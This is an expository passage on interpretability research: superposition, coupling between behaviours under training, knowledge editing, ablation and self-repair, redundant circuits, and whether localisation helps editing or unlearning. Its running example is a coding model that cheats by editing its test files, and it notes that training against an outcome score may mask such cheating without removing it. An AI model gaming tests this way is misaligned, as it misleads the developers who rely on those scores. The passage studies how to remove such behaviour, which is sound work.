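In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) found a second reason that one neuron can come to respond to unrelated features, which applies even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. A network starts with random weights, so by chance one neuron may respond more strongly than any other to both dogs and aeroplanes. Training then strengthens both responses. This happens only if something favours storing each feature in few neurons, such as a penalty on the total size of activations. Under such a penalty, a feature's larger weights grow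 and its smaller ones shrink, so the neuron that started with the largest weight for a feature usually ends up representing all of it.

Spare neurons make these collisions rarer but don't eliminate them. With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, there are 32,640 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 4,096 chance of starting on the same neuron, so about eight pairs will. In roughly half of these, both features push the neuron in the same direction, so its output doesn't distinguish them, and training separates them to reduce the loss. In the other half, they push it in opposite directions, and a ReLU can keep their signals distinct, as in the example with +1 and −1. If those two features never occur together, the loss is the same as it would be with separate neurons, so the gradient doesn't separate them. This result depends heavily on how often the features occur together, because each co-occurrence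 increases the loss and so produces a gradient that pushes them apart.

### Two overlapping behaviours

The simplest model of overlap is a linear readout, $f_i = w\cdot d_i$, where $w$ is the parameter vector and $d_i$ is a fixed direction for behaviour $i$. The gradient of $f_i$ with respect to $w$ is $d_i$, so the coupling between behaviours $i$ and $j$ is $d_i\cdot d_j$.

Let A be the tendency to edit tests and B the tendency to write tests when asked, with directions $d_A$ and $d_B$ of length 1 that are 60° apart. The dot product of the two directions is 0.5, so subtracting $d_A$ from $w$ lowers A by 1 and B by 0.5.

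The developer can prevent this by putting B into the objective, with a loss that penalises any change in B as well as the excess in A. The step that satisfies both is

$$\Delta w = -\tfrac{4}{3}\,d_A + \tfrac{2}{3}\,d_B$$

which changes A by $-\tfrac43 + \tfrac13 = -1$ and B by $-\tfrac23+\tfrac23 = 0$. Gradient descent with small steps and equal weight on the two errors gets there by a detour. B first drops, by at most 0.19, and then recovers as its own error starts to push back. A run that stops early would leave some of the damage in place. The breeder's equation gives the same answer: with the $G$ above, a breeder who wants to change only the first trait has to select against it with strength 4/3 and in favour of the second with strength 2/3.

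Overlap alone doesn't prevent training from changing one behaviour by itself, but it makes the step longer by a factor of $1/\sin\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the directions. At 60° the corrected step is about 15% longer than the uncorrected one, and at 10° it is nearly six times as long. A longer step can have a larger effect on a third behaviour that the correction didn't include. This is the correction's main practical weakness, because nobody can list everything a language model does.

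### Three behaviours in a plane

Now take three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart, like the triangles of Elhage and colleagues. They add up to zero, so for every possible $w$

$$f_1+f_2+f_3 = w\cdot(d_1+d_2+d_3) = 0$$

No step can change only one output. Subtracting $d_1$ from $w$ lowers the first output by 1 and raises each of the others by 0.5. If the objective includes all three outputs with equal weight, the first falls by only 2/3 and the others still rise by 1/3 each.

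The 60° example had two directions in two dimensions, so each had a part that the other lacked. Here there are more directions than dimensions, and each direction is a linear combination of the others. An output can change alone only if its gradient is not a linear combination of the other outputs' gradients. With a linear readout, superposition always prevents at least some features from meeting this condition, and in a symmetric arrangement like the triangle, none of them meet it.

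### What nonlinearity changes

Adding a ReLU after each readout makes the triangle more flexible. If $w = d_1$, the readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the outputs after ReLU are 1, 0 and 0. Halving $w$ gives outputs of 0.5, 0 and 0, so only the first output changes. The readouts still sum to zero, but the other two rise from −0.5 to −0.25, and ReLU outputs zero for both values.

This slack is limited, because a step large enough to take $w$ past zero to $-0.2\,d_1$ gives readouts of −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Pushing the first behaviour too far down has switched the other two on. Small steps would stop at zero, where the ReLU's slope is zero.

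Training a network with several layers can also change the directions. If $d_1$ is itself adjustable and $w$ has length 1, subtracting $w$ from $d_1$ lowers the first output by 1 and leaves the others alone. In a real network, however, earlier layers compute $d_1$, and their parameters also help to compute other features, so the developer has the same problem one layer further back. In a network with billions of parameters, the gradients of a few thousand behaviours will seldom be exact linear combinations of one another, so a step that changes only one of those behaviours probably exists in most cases. Whether training takes that step depends on which behaviours the objective is designed to preserve.

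### Overlap between facts

Research on knowledge editing, which changes single facts in a trained model, provides some evidence from real networks. Several editing methods treat the output matrix of an MLP as a store that maps keys (patterns of neuron activation) to values (what the MLP then writes). They solve directly for a change to the matrix that gives one key a new value. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what this does to the value of any other key $k_j$. It shifts by the edited fact's own change, multiplied by

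$$p(k_e,k_j)=\frac{k_e^{T}C^{-1}k_j}{k_e^{T}C^{-1}k_e}$$

where $k_e$ is the edited key and $C$ is computed from all the keys the matrix has to serve. Apart from the correction by $C$, this is the dot product of the 60° example, and it is zero only if the keys are perpendicular after that correction.

Hu and colleagues measured $p$ in models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families and found overlap in every layer of every model. Most pairs of facts had a $p$ very close to zero, a few had a much larger value, and larger models had less overlap. They conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason these methods ruin a model after dozens or hundreds of edits. Overlap surely contributes, but it is less clear that it explains the whole collapse. Because $p$ averages about zero, side effects of opposite sign should partly cancel.

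Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tested a quantity closer to $K$, the cosine between the gradients of two facts, which is $K$ divided by the lengths of the gradients. They edited facts in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B and checked whether related facts changed as they should. For instance, if an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the model should also say that he speaks Arabic. Edits carried over better when the cosine was higher, with a correlation of up to 0.85. However, the cosine was also high between a statement and its negation, and the edited models still tended to answer Syria, wrongly, when asked which country DiCaprio is *not* a citizen of. In a bilingual model, the cosine between English and Chinese versions of a fact was close to zero, and edits carried over poorly between the two languages.

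However, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation for facts that the edit should have left alone. They take this as a sign that the measure is specific to changes that ought to spread. But a developer would want warning of collateral changes, and the cosine didn't predict them. This may be partly because the editing methods change a few matrices using their own formulas instead of taking a gradient step on all the parameters. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their study is purely correlational.

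### Circuits that serve several tasks

Models also reuse whole computations. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT2-Medium. In one, a sentence mentions Matthew and Robert, then says that Robert gave a ring to somebody, and the model has to continue with "Matthew". In the other, the prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one of them. To find the attention heads that mattered for each task, the researchers worked backwards from the output, replacing a head's activations on one prompt with its activations on another and measuring how much the answer changed.

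The model uses much the same procedure for both tasks. Some heads detect that a word has occurred before, and later heads copy a word from the prompt into the answer. In between, the name task uses heads that steer the copying away from the repeated name, whereas the colour task uses heads that steer it towards the right object. When each circuit is taken to be the top 2% of heads for its task, the two circuits contain 32 different heads in total, and 25 of these (78%) are in both.

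GPT2-Medium scored only 49.6% on the colour task. The heads that steer copying away from a word were active, but their signal was spread over all the colours and didn't help. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to act as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the name circuit. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap count, which depends on the 2% cut-off and leaves out the MLPs.

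Reuse on this scale isn't universal. Merullo and colleagues point to a number-comparison circuit in the smaller GPT2-Small that shares essentially no heads or behaviours with that model's name circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) also reviews later studies and concludes that nobody should assume either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

The 78% overlap in heads doesn't measure how much of a training update would carry over from one task to the other, because Merullo and colleagues did no training and two tasks can use separate directions inside one head. But if a developer penalised the model for copying names, the gradient would plausibly act on the copying heads, which the colour task also relies on.

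### Training models with different amounts of entanglement

This suggests that the more structure two bodies of knowledge share (the more entangled they are), the more training that removes one will damage the other. Earlier studies tested this only indirectly, by varying the data or the training method on the same model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) varied the model instead.

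Researchers trained six language models with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia. They used selective gradient masking, which confines what a model learns from chosen data, here the biology articles, to a small set of parameters. They applied it to the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of training steps, with a different share for each model. They then used three measures to compare the final-layer activations on biology articles with those on other articles. On all three measures, the biology activations separated further from the rest as the share of masked training rose. The largest increase came between 40% and 60%, so the models fell into two clusters.

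Wybitul and colleagues then tried to make every model forget biology. Unlearning experiments use a forget set of data whose effects should be removed and a retain set of data whose effects should stay. Here the forget set was the biology articles, and the retain set was articles on unrelated subjects such as history and geography. The researchers applied three methods, with several settings each and five random seeds per setting, and compared the models when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. The retain cost is how much the loss on the retain set had risen by then.

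| Method | How it removes knowledge | Retain cost in the most disentangled models, compared with the model trained without masking |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Raises the loss on biology while lowering it on the retain set | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularisation | Moves the weights far from their old values while keeping the loss on the retain set low | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping standard errors |
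| RMU | Scrambles internal activations on biology and holds them steady on the retain set | About 4 times lower |

Gradient ascent is the clearest and most relevant case because its loss depends only on the model's outputs. The coupling formula also applies most directly to it, since each step that worsens the predictions on biology changes the other predictions in proportion to $K$. Weight divergence regularisation uses no biology text in its loss. It removes whatever the retain set doesn't preserve, which may be why entanglement made less difference there. RMU didn't fit the pattern, as its side effects were tiny for every model and the model with 20% masked training did about as well as the disentangled cluster.

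The researchers also measured the damage to neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry, which none of the methods tried to protect. Gradient ascent again did about four times as much damage in the most entangled model as in the disentangled ones. With weight divergence regularisation, the average damage followed the expected order, though the errors overlapped. RMU showed no clear order.

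Wybitul and colleagues caution that, although their design rules out differences in data and in unlearning method, the change in how they trained the models may have affected more than entanglement. It likely also affected where the knowledge is stored. Masking pushes biology knowledge into one attention head out of 32 and 64 MLP neurons out of 4,096 in each layer, so the disentangled models store it in a more concentrated form. The unlearning methods were not given this location, but the gradient on biology text may still be larger in those parameters. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the benefit of less shared structure from the benefit of having the knowledge in one place.

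## What happens when a component is removed

Ablation tests a much larger change in a component than a gradient does. The resulting change in the network's output depends partly on what replaces the component and on how the rest of the network responds, so it is a less direct measure of what the component does than it seems.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Later layers still need a value from the removed component, so an ablation always replaces the component's activation with something else. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its activation on another prompt, usually a random one. If the researcher picks that prompt deliberately, the method is usually called patching.

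The value used to replace a component can change whether that component appears to matter. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested the small model Qwen3-0.6B on ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. It measured the margin, which is the model's score (logit) for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. Setting 12 selected MLP neurons to zero cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their averages over other capital questions, or with their values from one such question, also had almost no effect.

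This is because these neurons' activations hardly varied between questions. The answer depended on this steady signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carried information about Paris or any other city. Someone using only zero ablation might have concluded that the neurons store capitals.

### Direct and total effects

Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can calculate a component's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to a token's logit while everything else stays fixed. Its total effect is the change in the logit when they ablate the component and let all later layers recompute. An early layer can have a large total effect and almost no direct effect, because it changes the logit mainly through later layers.

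The total effect can also be smaller than the direct effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit of the right answer, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes both the 1 and the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The same would happen if the neuron did nothing while the head was working and added 0.7 once the head was ablated. Either way, the 0.7 difference between the two effects counts as self-repair, meaning that later components partly make up for an ablated one in the same forward pass, without retraining.

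### Studies of self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from each of 15 other prompts in turn. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP layers normally lower the score of the leading token, and they lowered it less after the ablation. These reactions were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

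Wang and colleagues had already found "backup" heads in GPT-2 Small and suspected that dropout had caused them. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which would plausibly favor networks with backups. But Chinchilla also compensates for removed components and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues speculate, but did not test, that gradient descent itself sometimes breaks components during training, which would have a similar effect.

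Because a whole layer is a large component to remove and factual prompts are a narrow sample, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads on ordinary pretraining text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, using a million tokens for most of their models. Many heads in later layers still showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and very noisy. For the same head, the layers after it sometimes restored almost none of its contribution and sometimes restored more than it had contributed.

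Part of the repair involves no reaction from any head or neuron. Before the model computes its logits, a normalisation step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division shrinks everything else by less. If $S'$ is the new divisor and $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's direct effect, and no other component reacts, then

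$$\Delta\,\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

For example, if a logit is 15, a head's direct effect is 0.5, and the divisor shrinks enough to make $S/S' = 1.02$, removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5. The rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as rough.

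They traced much of the rest to a few neurons that normally counteract the head and do so less once it is removed. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that compensated most in the last MLP layer often made up for 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. The neurons that compensated differed between prompts, so a developer couldn't list them once and remove them too.

### Counterweights and backups

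These results leave open whether the later components respond to damage or do the same thing all the time. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models had to judge whether a statement was true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' activations in steps from their value on a true statement to their value on a matching false one, and measured how much other components contributed at each step.

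As the main neurons' signal weakened, 68 of the 81 downstream components changed roughly in a straight line, whereas a component that switches on in an emergency should stay flat and then jump. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights, whose support for the verdict grew as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of an opposition already present in the intact model. They had selected components that write words related to truth or falsehood, so these proportions may not hold for other components. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. But the interventions differ, and swapping an activation for its opposite doesn't necessarily shorten the stream as deleting it does.

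A gradual response can still be strong enough to mask the effect of removing a whole group of heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-2 Small on the name task that Merullo and colleagues used. Removing the three heads that mainly copy the name to the output lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight known backup heads raised their own contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding those backup heads at their original outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57.

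Gong and colleagues look for such backups by measuring how much the effect of ablating a head grows once the main heads are removed. Given a randomly chosen known backup and a randomly chosen other head, this method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examines only the intact model. The method requires knowing the main heads first.

Larger models may repair themselves less. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models on the name task, removing copying heads until the direct loss was about 0.8 logits. The margin rose slightly in the smallest model (410 million parameters) and fell by 0.58 in the largest (12 billion). Before the removal, suppressing heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so the smallest had more suppression to lose.

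Even the 12-billion-parameter model showed some self-repair. When Gupta and colleagues prevented its suppressing heads and main backup heads from reacting, the loss rose from 0.58 to 1.02. The trend also comes mainly from one task and one family of models from 2023. Even the largest of these is small by current standards, so it is risky to assume that self-repair disappears in the models developers now use.

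### Several circuits for one behaviour

If components can substitute for one another, there may be no single answer to which of them produce a behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit could be read as a series of logical steps in about 536 consistent ways.

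The count of 85 overstates the variety, because circuits that differ by one connection are counted separately. The number of explanations also fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, up to about four, presumably because it had less spare capacity. Language models perform far more tasks than that, but they are far larger, and larger networks had more explanations in these experiments.

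Researchers can't check every circuit in a language model, but they can run a search repeatedly. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using a method that removes connections one by one and keeps those whose removal affects the output. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, and the researchers varied how common the tokens were. Circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but a circuit found on one kind of token generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The differences seem to come from the search, which has to choose among connections that can replace one another.

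In contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that varying seven choices in the analysis produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. Both findings may be right for their own tasks and methods. Either way, finding one circuit that reproduces a behaviour doesn't show that a developer has found every part that can produce it.

Yavuz found similar redundancy at the level of neurons. The experiment used two-step questions, such as one that leads first to Simba, the main character of *The Lion King*, and then to the answer, Scar, the villain. Patching 12 neurons with their activations from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made the model prefer Simba. Across three small models, such patches flipped the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, the 12 neurons contained two non-overlapping groups that could each flip the answer alone.

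### What an outcome score registers

A developer looking for the source of cheating might ablate one head at a time and measure how often the model still edits the test file. If other heads take over the removed head's function each time, the rate hardly changes, and no head appears to contribute to the cheating. Backups are even harder to detect than the heads they replace. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a component that does nothing.

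A small example shows what this means for training. Let the output be

$$y = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(c - 2a)$$

with $a = 1$ and $c = 1$, where the ReLU term is the backup. The backup contributes 0, so ablating it changes nothing. Ablating $a$ changes nothing either, because the backup then rises to 1. Only ablating both brings the output to 0.

Now suppose a developer penalises the output and training can adjust $a$ and $c$. At first training lowers only $a$, and the output falls with it until $a$ reaches 0.5. If $a$ falls any further, the backup switches on and raises the output again. From then on, some steps lower $a$ while others raise $a$ and lower $c$, and the output falls a fifth as fast as before. Continued training does weaken the backup, but a developer who stopped when the output had halved would leave it intact.

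Counterweights, components that partly cancel the effect of others, cause a different problem. Let the output be $y = x(1-k)$, where $x = 1$ is the source of a behaviour and $k = 0.7$ is the share that a later component cancels. The derivative of the output is 0.3 with respect to $x$ and −1 with respect to $k$, so a penalty on the output mostly strengthens the cancellation. Under gradient flow, $x^2 - (1-k)^2$ stays constant, so when the output reaches 0, $k$ has risen to 1 and $x$ has fallen only to about 0.95. The score is as good as if training had removed the source, even though the source is almost as strong as before. The exact split depends on how the weights are scaled.

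The same small derivative makes a component harder to keep. If training on something else damages $x$, the output changes by only 0.3 times the damage, so training on the outcome does little to repair it.

Large ablation effects are ambiguous too, because they don't show that a component has only one function. In the capital-city experiment, the same neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions. Removing a copying head might badly damage performance on the name task, but researchers would need a separate test to find that Merullo and colleagues' colour task also relies on it.

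### When removal is clean

Some ablations seem to remove one behaviour without affecting others. Rushing and Nanda mention that induction heads and previous-token heads don't appear to undergo self-repair. They call this evidence anecdotal, and suggest that a model may have dedicated heads for these basic operations because every prompt requires them.

In a more controlled case, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules and a cue that showed which one applied. One rule required copying a token from the prompt, and the other required ignoring the prompt and recalling a memorised pairing. In six of the trained models, ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of components. The two rules need different information, and the training data often required one without the other. Gradient routing is meant to produce a similar separation.

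Removing a direction can be cleaner than removing a head because it blocks one form of self-repair. The intervention replaces the residual stream $h$ with $h - (h\cdot d)\,d$ after every layer, where $d$ is a unit vector along the direction. This also removes anything a later head writes along $d$, whereas later heads can still restore the signal after a single head is ablated. It would not remove a backup signal written along another direction.

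Removing a direction is clean only if nothing else uses it. If three features have directions 120° apart, as in the triangles Elhage and colleagues describe, removing one direction also weakens the other two features by a quarter. To call a removal clean, a developer would need to show that the behaviour also disappears under mean or resample ablation, that no backup component restores it on other prompts, and that unrelated behaviours stay the same.

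## Whether finding where a behaviour is stored shows where to change it

A developer who has found the components that seem to make a coding model edit its test files might train only those components and freeze the rest. This plan assumes that the best place to change a behaviour is where the model stores it. Researchers have mostly tested this assumption on facts, because a fact has a short right answer that is easy to score.

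### Causal tracing and ROME

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which looks for the activations that carry a fact, and ROME, which rewrites the fact by editing one matrix. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate causal tracing with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". It takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save its activations. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
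2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors that represent the words "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but overwrite the activation at one token and one layer with the saved one, and let the later layers recompute.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability comes back.

The tracing effect is the recovered share:

$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

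If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.5, the effect would be about 0.54. In practice, researchers restore several neighbouring layers together, so the result indicates a region rather than a single layer.

Averaged over many facts, the largest effects for MLPs appeared in the early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues therefore had ROME edit an MLP there, by default in layer 6 of the 28 layers of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. ROME is one of the editing methods that treat the MLP's output matrix $W_2$ as a store of keys and values. Its key $k$ comes from the last token of the subject, and the old value is $W_2k$ (leaving out the constant $b_2$). ROME first searches for a value $v^*$ that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes the matrix by

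$$\Delta W = \frac{(v^* - W_2k)\,(C^{-1}k)^T}{k^TC^{-1}k}$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in a large sample of text. Multiplying the new matrix by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$. The change is a column vector times a row vector, which is why researchers call it a rank-one edit. Its side effects on other facts depend on the overlap between keys that Hu and colleagues measured.

### Where GPT-J stores a fact and where an edit works

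The layer where a single fact is stored often differs from the average across facts. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, and many seemed to be stored in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit. If location matters, an edit at layer 6 should work better on facts stored near layer 6 than on facts stored elsewhere.

Hase and colleagues edited each fact at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, so edits tended to work slightly worse where the tracing effect was larger. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

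ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain, and most of the 94.7% probably comes from failures at the last layer. But across four editing methods and five kinds of edit, the layer still explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points. Two of these kinds of edit lowered or raised the probability of the true answer instead of inserting a false one. Lowering it is closest to what the developer of the cheating model wants, and tracing didn't help there either.

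Tracing was most useful for a variant called Fact Forcing, in which the researchers leave the noise on the subject and change the weights until the model gives the true answer anyway. This edit has the same input and goal as causal tracing. When they made it by fine-tuning, tracing explained an extra 3% of the variance, a small but statistically clear effect. Always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than following the tracing results. Fact Forcing has little practical use, because models rarely need to answer questions with a scrambled subject, but the result suggests that part of the mismatch comes from the noise, which tracing adds and ordinary editing doesn't.

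An edit can work at a layer that doesn't store the fact, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose layer 16 adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" whenever the prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower. An edit at layer 6 that adds 5 to the logit of "Rome" on the same prompt makes the model answer "Rome", even though layer 16 still adds 3 to "Paris". Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to. They find this puzzling, since later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones. They conclude that where a model stores a fact is a different question from where best to change it.

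An override of this kind gets a high score, but it leaves the old fact in the network. If a differently worded prompt fails to trigger the edit at layer 6, the model will answer "Paris" again.

### Unlearning in the right and the wrong place

Unlearning should be a harder test, because it aims to remove knowledge rather than just override it. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to forget a tenth of TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. Three published localisation methods each picked the 10% of MLP neurons that seemed most relevant, and training then changed only those neurons' output weights (their columns of $W_2$). In both models, picking neurons at random gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retaining than any of the three methods, though in the Llama model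 the margin over the best method was tiny (0.529 against 0.525).

The localisation methods may have picked the wrong neurons. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew the right ones. They first fine-tuned a model on the retain set, then taught it the forget set by changing only the output columns of a randomly chosen 10% of the neurons. Finally, they made it unlearn the forget set by changing either the same columns or an equally large random set of columns elsewhere.

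Knowing the right place to make the change made no detectable difference. The researchers compared the right and wrong places using four unlearning methods in two models on two measures, and the smallest of the 16 p-values was 0.31. In several comparisons, unlearning worked slightly better in the wrong place. They also used a more direct training signal in the Llama model, training each MLP's output to move towards its output in the model that had never learned the forget set. Again, the right and wrong columns could be trained to do this about equally well.

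Suppose, for example, that neurons A and B write to the same place and both have an activation of 1 on a question from the forget set. Learning the answer added 1 to A's outgoing weight. Unlearning can subtract 1 from either A's weight or B's, and the layer's output on that question will be the same. Scores based on answers to the forget-set questions will therefore be the same for both solutions. But if unlearning changed B, a prompt that activates only A will still bring the answer back in full, and a prompt that activates only B will get an output that is wrong by 1, which is a collateral change.

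There is some evidence that published unlearning methods tend to leave the stored knowledge in place. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked which words parameter vectors make more likely, and found hundreds of vectors in two open models that each encode a single concept. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use when the model ran. Ablating the vectors directly removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

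### Changing the lookup or the readout

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) give the best evidence that localisation can help, in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, and found that edits guided by it often did no better than updating the whole model. They attribute this to such methods measuring effects on the output, which favours the components that extract and format an answer, even if the knowledge comes from elsewhere.

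Earlier research had divided factual recall into stages. When a prompt names an athlete, certain MLP layers look up the athlete's sport and add it to the residual stream at the name's position. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Guo and colleagues reasoned that an edit to the extraction stage leaves the sport in the stream, where the model can still use it if the question is asked in another form. An edit to the lookup stage should prevent the sport from being added to the stream.

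To find the lookup layers, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they took the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly as the lookup layers. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers to make the model give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, with other terms in the loss to preserve the remaining facts and general text prediction. For comparison, they separately fine-tuned components chosen by causal tracing, randomly chosen components and the whole model.

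The difference appeared when the researchers switched from the training format, "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of", to multiple-choice questions. Models with edited lookup layers then gave the new answer more often than the others, by more than 40%. In another test, the researchers retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and then asked about the other half. Up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten information returned in models edited using causal tracing, compared with about 20% in models with edited lookup layers.

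Probes could also recover the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models edited at the components found by causal tracing, and much less often from those of models with edited lookup layers. This is weaker evidence than the multiple-choice and relearning tests, because Guo and colleagues had also used probes to choose the layers. However, the relearning test was informative only for this task. When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball player, relearning was easy whichever components they had edited, because a model that relearns half the players can guess the rest. On a more varied set of facts, no edited model relearned anything.

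These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. Hase and colleagues asked whether differences in where individual facts are stored predict where each fact is easiest to edit. Guo and colleagues chose one group of layers for a whole set of facts, and Hase and colleagues had also found that the choice of layer matters a great deal. The two groups also measured success differently. An override at the wrong layer fully succeeds if the test is whether the model gives the new answer to the original prompt, but fails if the old answer returns in a multiple-choice question.

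The two studies also used different kinds of knowledge. Lee and colleagues scattered the knowledge over random neurons throughout the model, so the right and wrong places had the same position in the computation. Guo and colleagues worked with facts from ordinary pretraining, where the lookup layers come before the components that extract the answer. Guo and colleagues' edits may have lasted because they were upstream of several routes to the answer, rather than because they hit exactly the weights that store it. The comparison with randomly chosen MLPs doesn't settle this, since it doesn't show whether editing neighbouring early layers would have worked as well.

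### Fixing the location first

Checking a localisation method requires knowing where the model stores a fact, but for an ordinary model the only way to find out is to use another localisation method. Even if the two agree, they may both be wrong. Lee and colleagues avoided this circularity in their controlled experiment by choosing where the facts would be stored before the model learned them. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) did the same on a larger scale and used the result to measure how precisely unlearning methods hit their target.

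They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with personal data about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own randomly drawn 5% of the weights, with no overlap. They masked gradients so that each group's data could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights. With shares of 1% or 2%, the models didn't memorise enough. Three of the groups supplied the forget set and the other three the retain set.

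Boglioni and colleagues then tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit builds on ROME and edits the output matrices of five early-to-middle MLPs. It is designed to leave the values of other keys unchanged. MemFlex uses gradients to select which modules to train. SimNPO can change any weight, and its loss lowers the probability of the forget-set answers, which makes it the closest of the three to ordinary outcome-based training. For comparison, they also tested an oracle that is told which weights hold the forget set and changes only those, raising the loss on the forget set and lowering it on the retain set.

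They measured precision as the probability that a randomly chosen forget-set weight gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other weight. The score reflects how much unlearning changed the weight or how far it reversed the original learning, and each method got the version that favoured it most. A value of 0.5 is chance. These are the results for email addresses:

| Method | Precision, 1B / 7B | Share of forgotten tokens still correct, 1B / 7B | Change on the general-knowledge test MMLU, in points, 1B / 7B |
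|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 / 0.500 | 63.2% / 37.1% | +0.1 / +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 / 0.500 | 36.8% / 1.6% | −1.5 / −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 / 0.512 | 17.7% / 9.8% | −1.8 / −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.915 / 0.911 | 1.6% / 1.6% | −1.2 / −1.5 |

Precision was nearly the same for birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licences. The oracle's high value is unsurprising, since it couldn't change any other weights.

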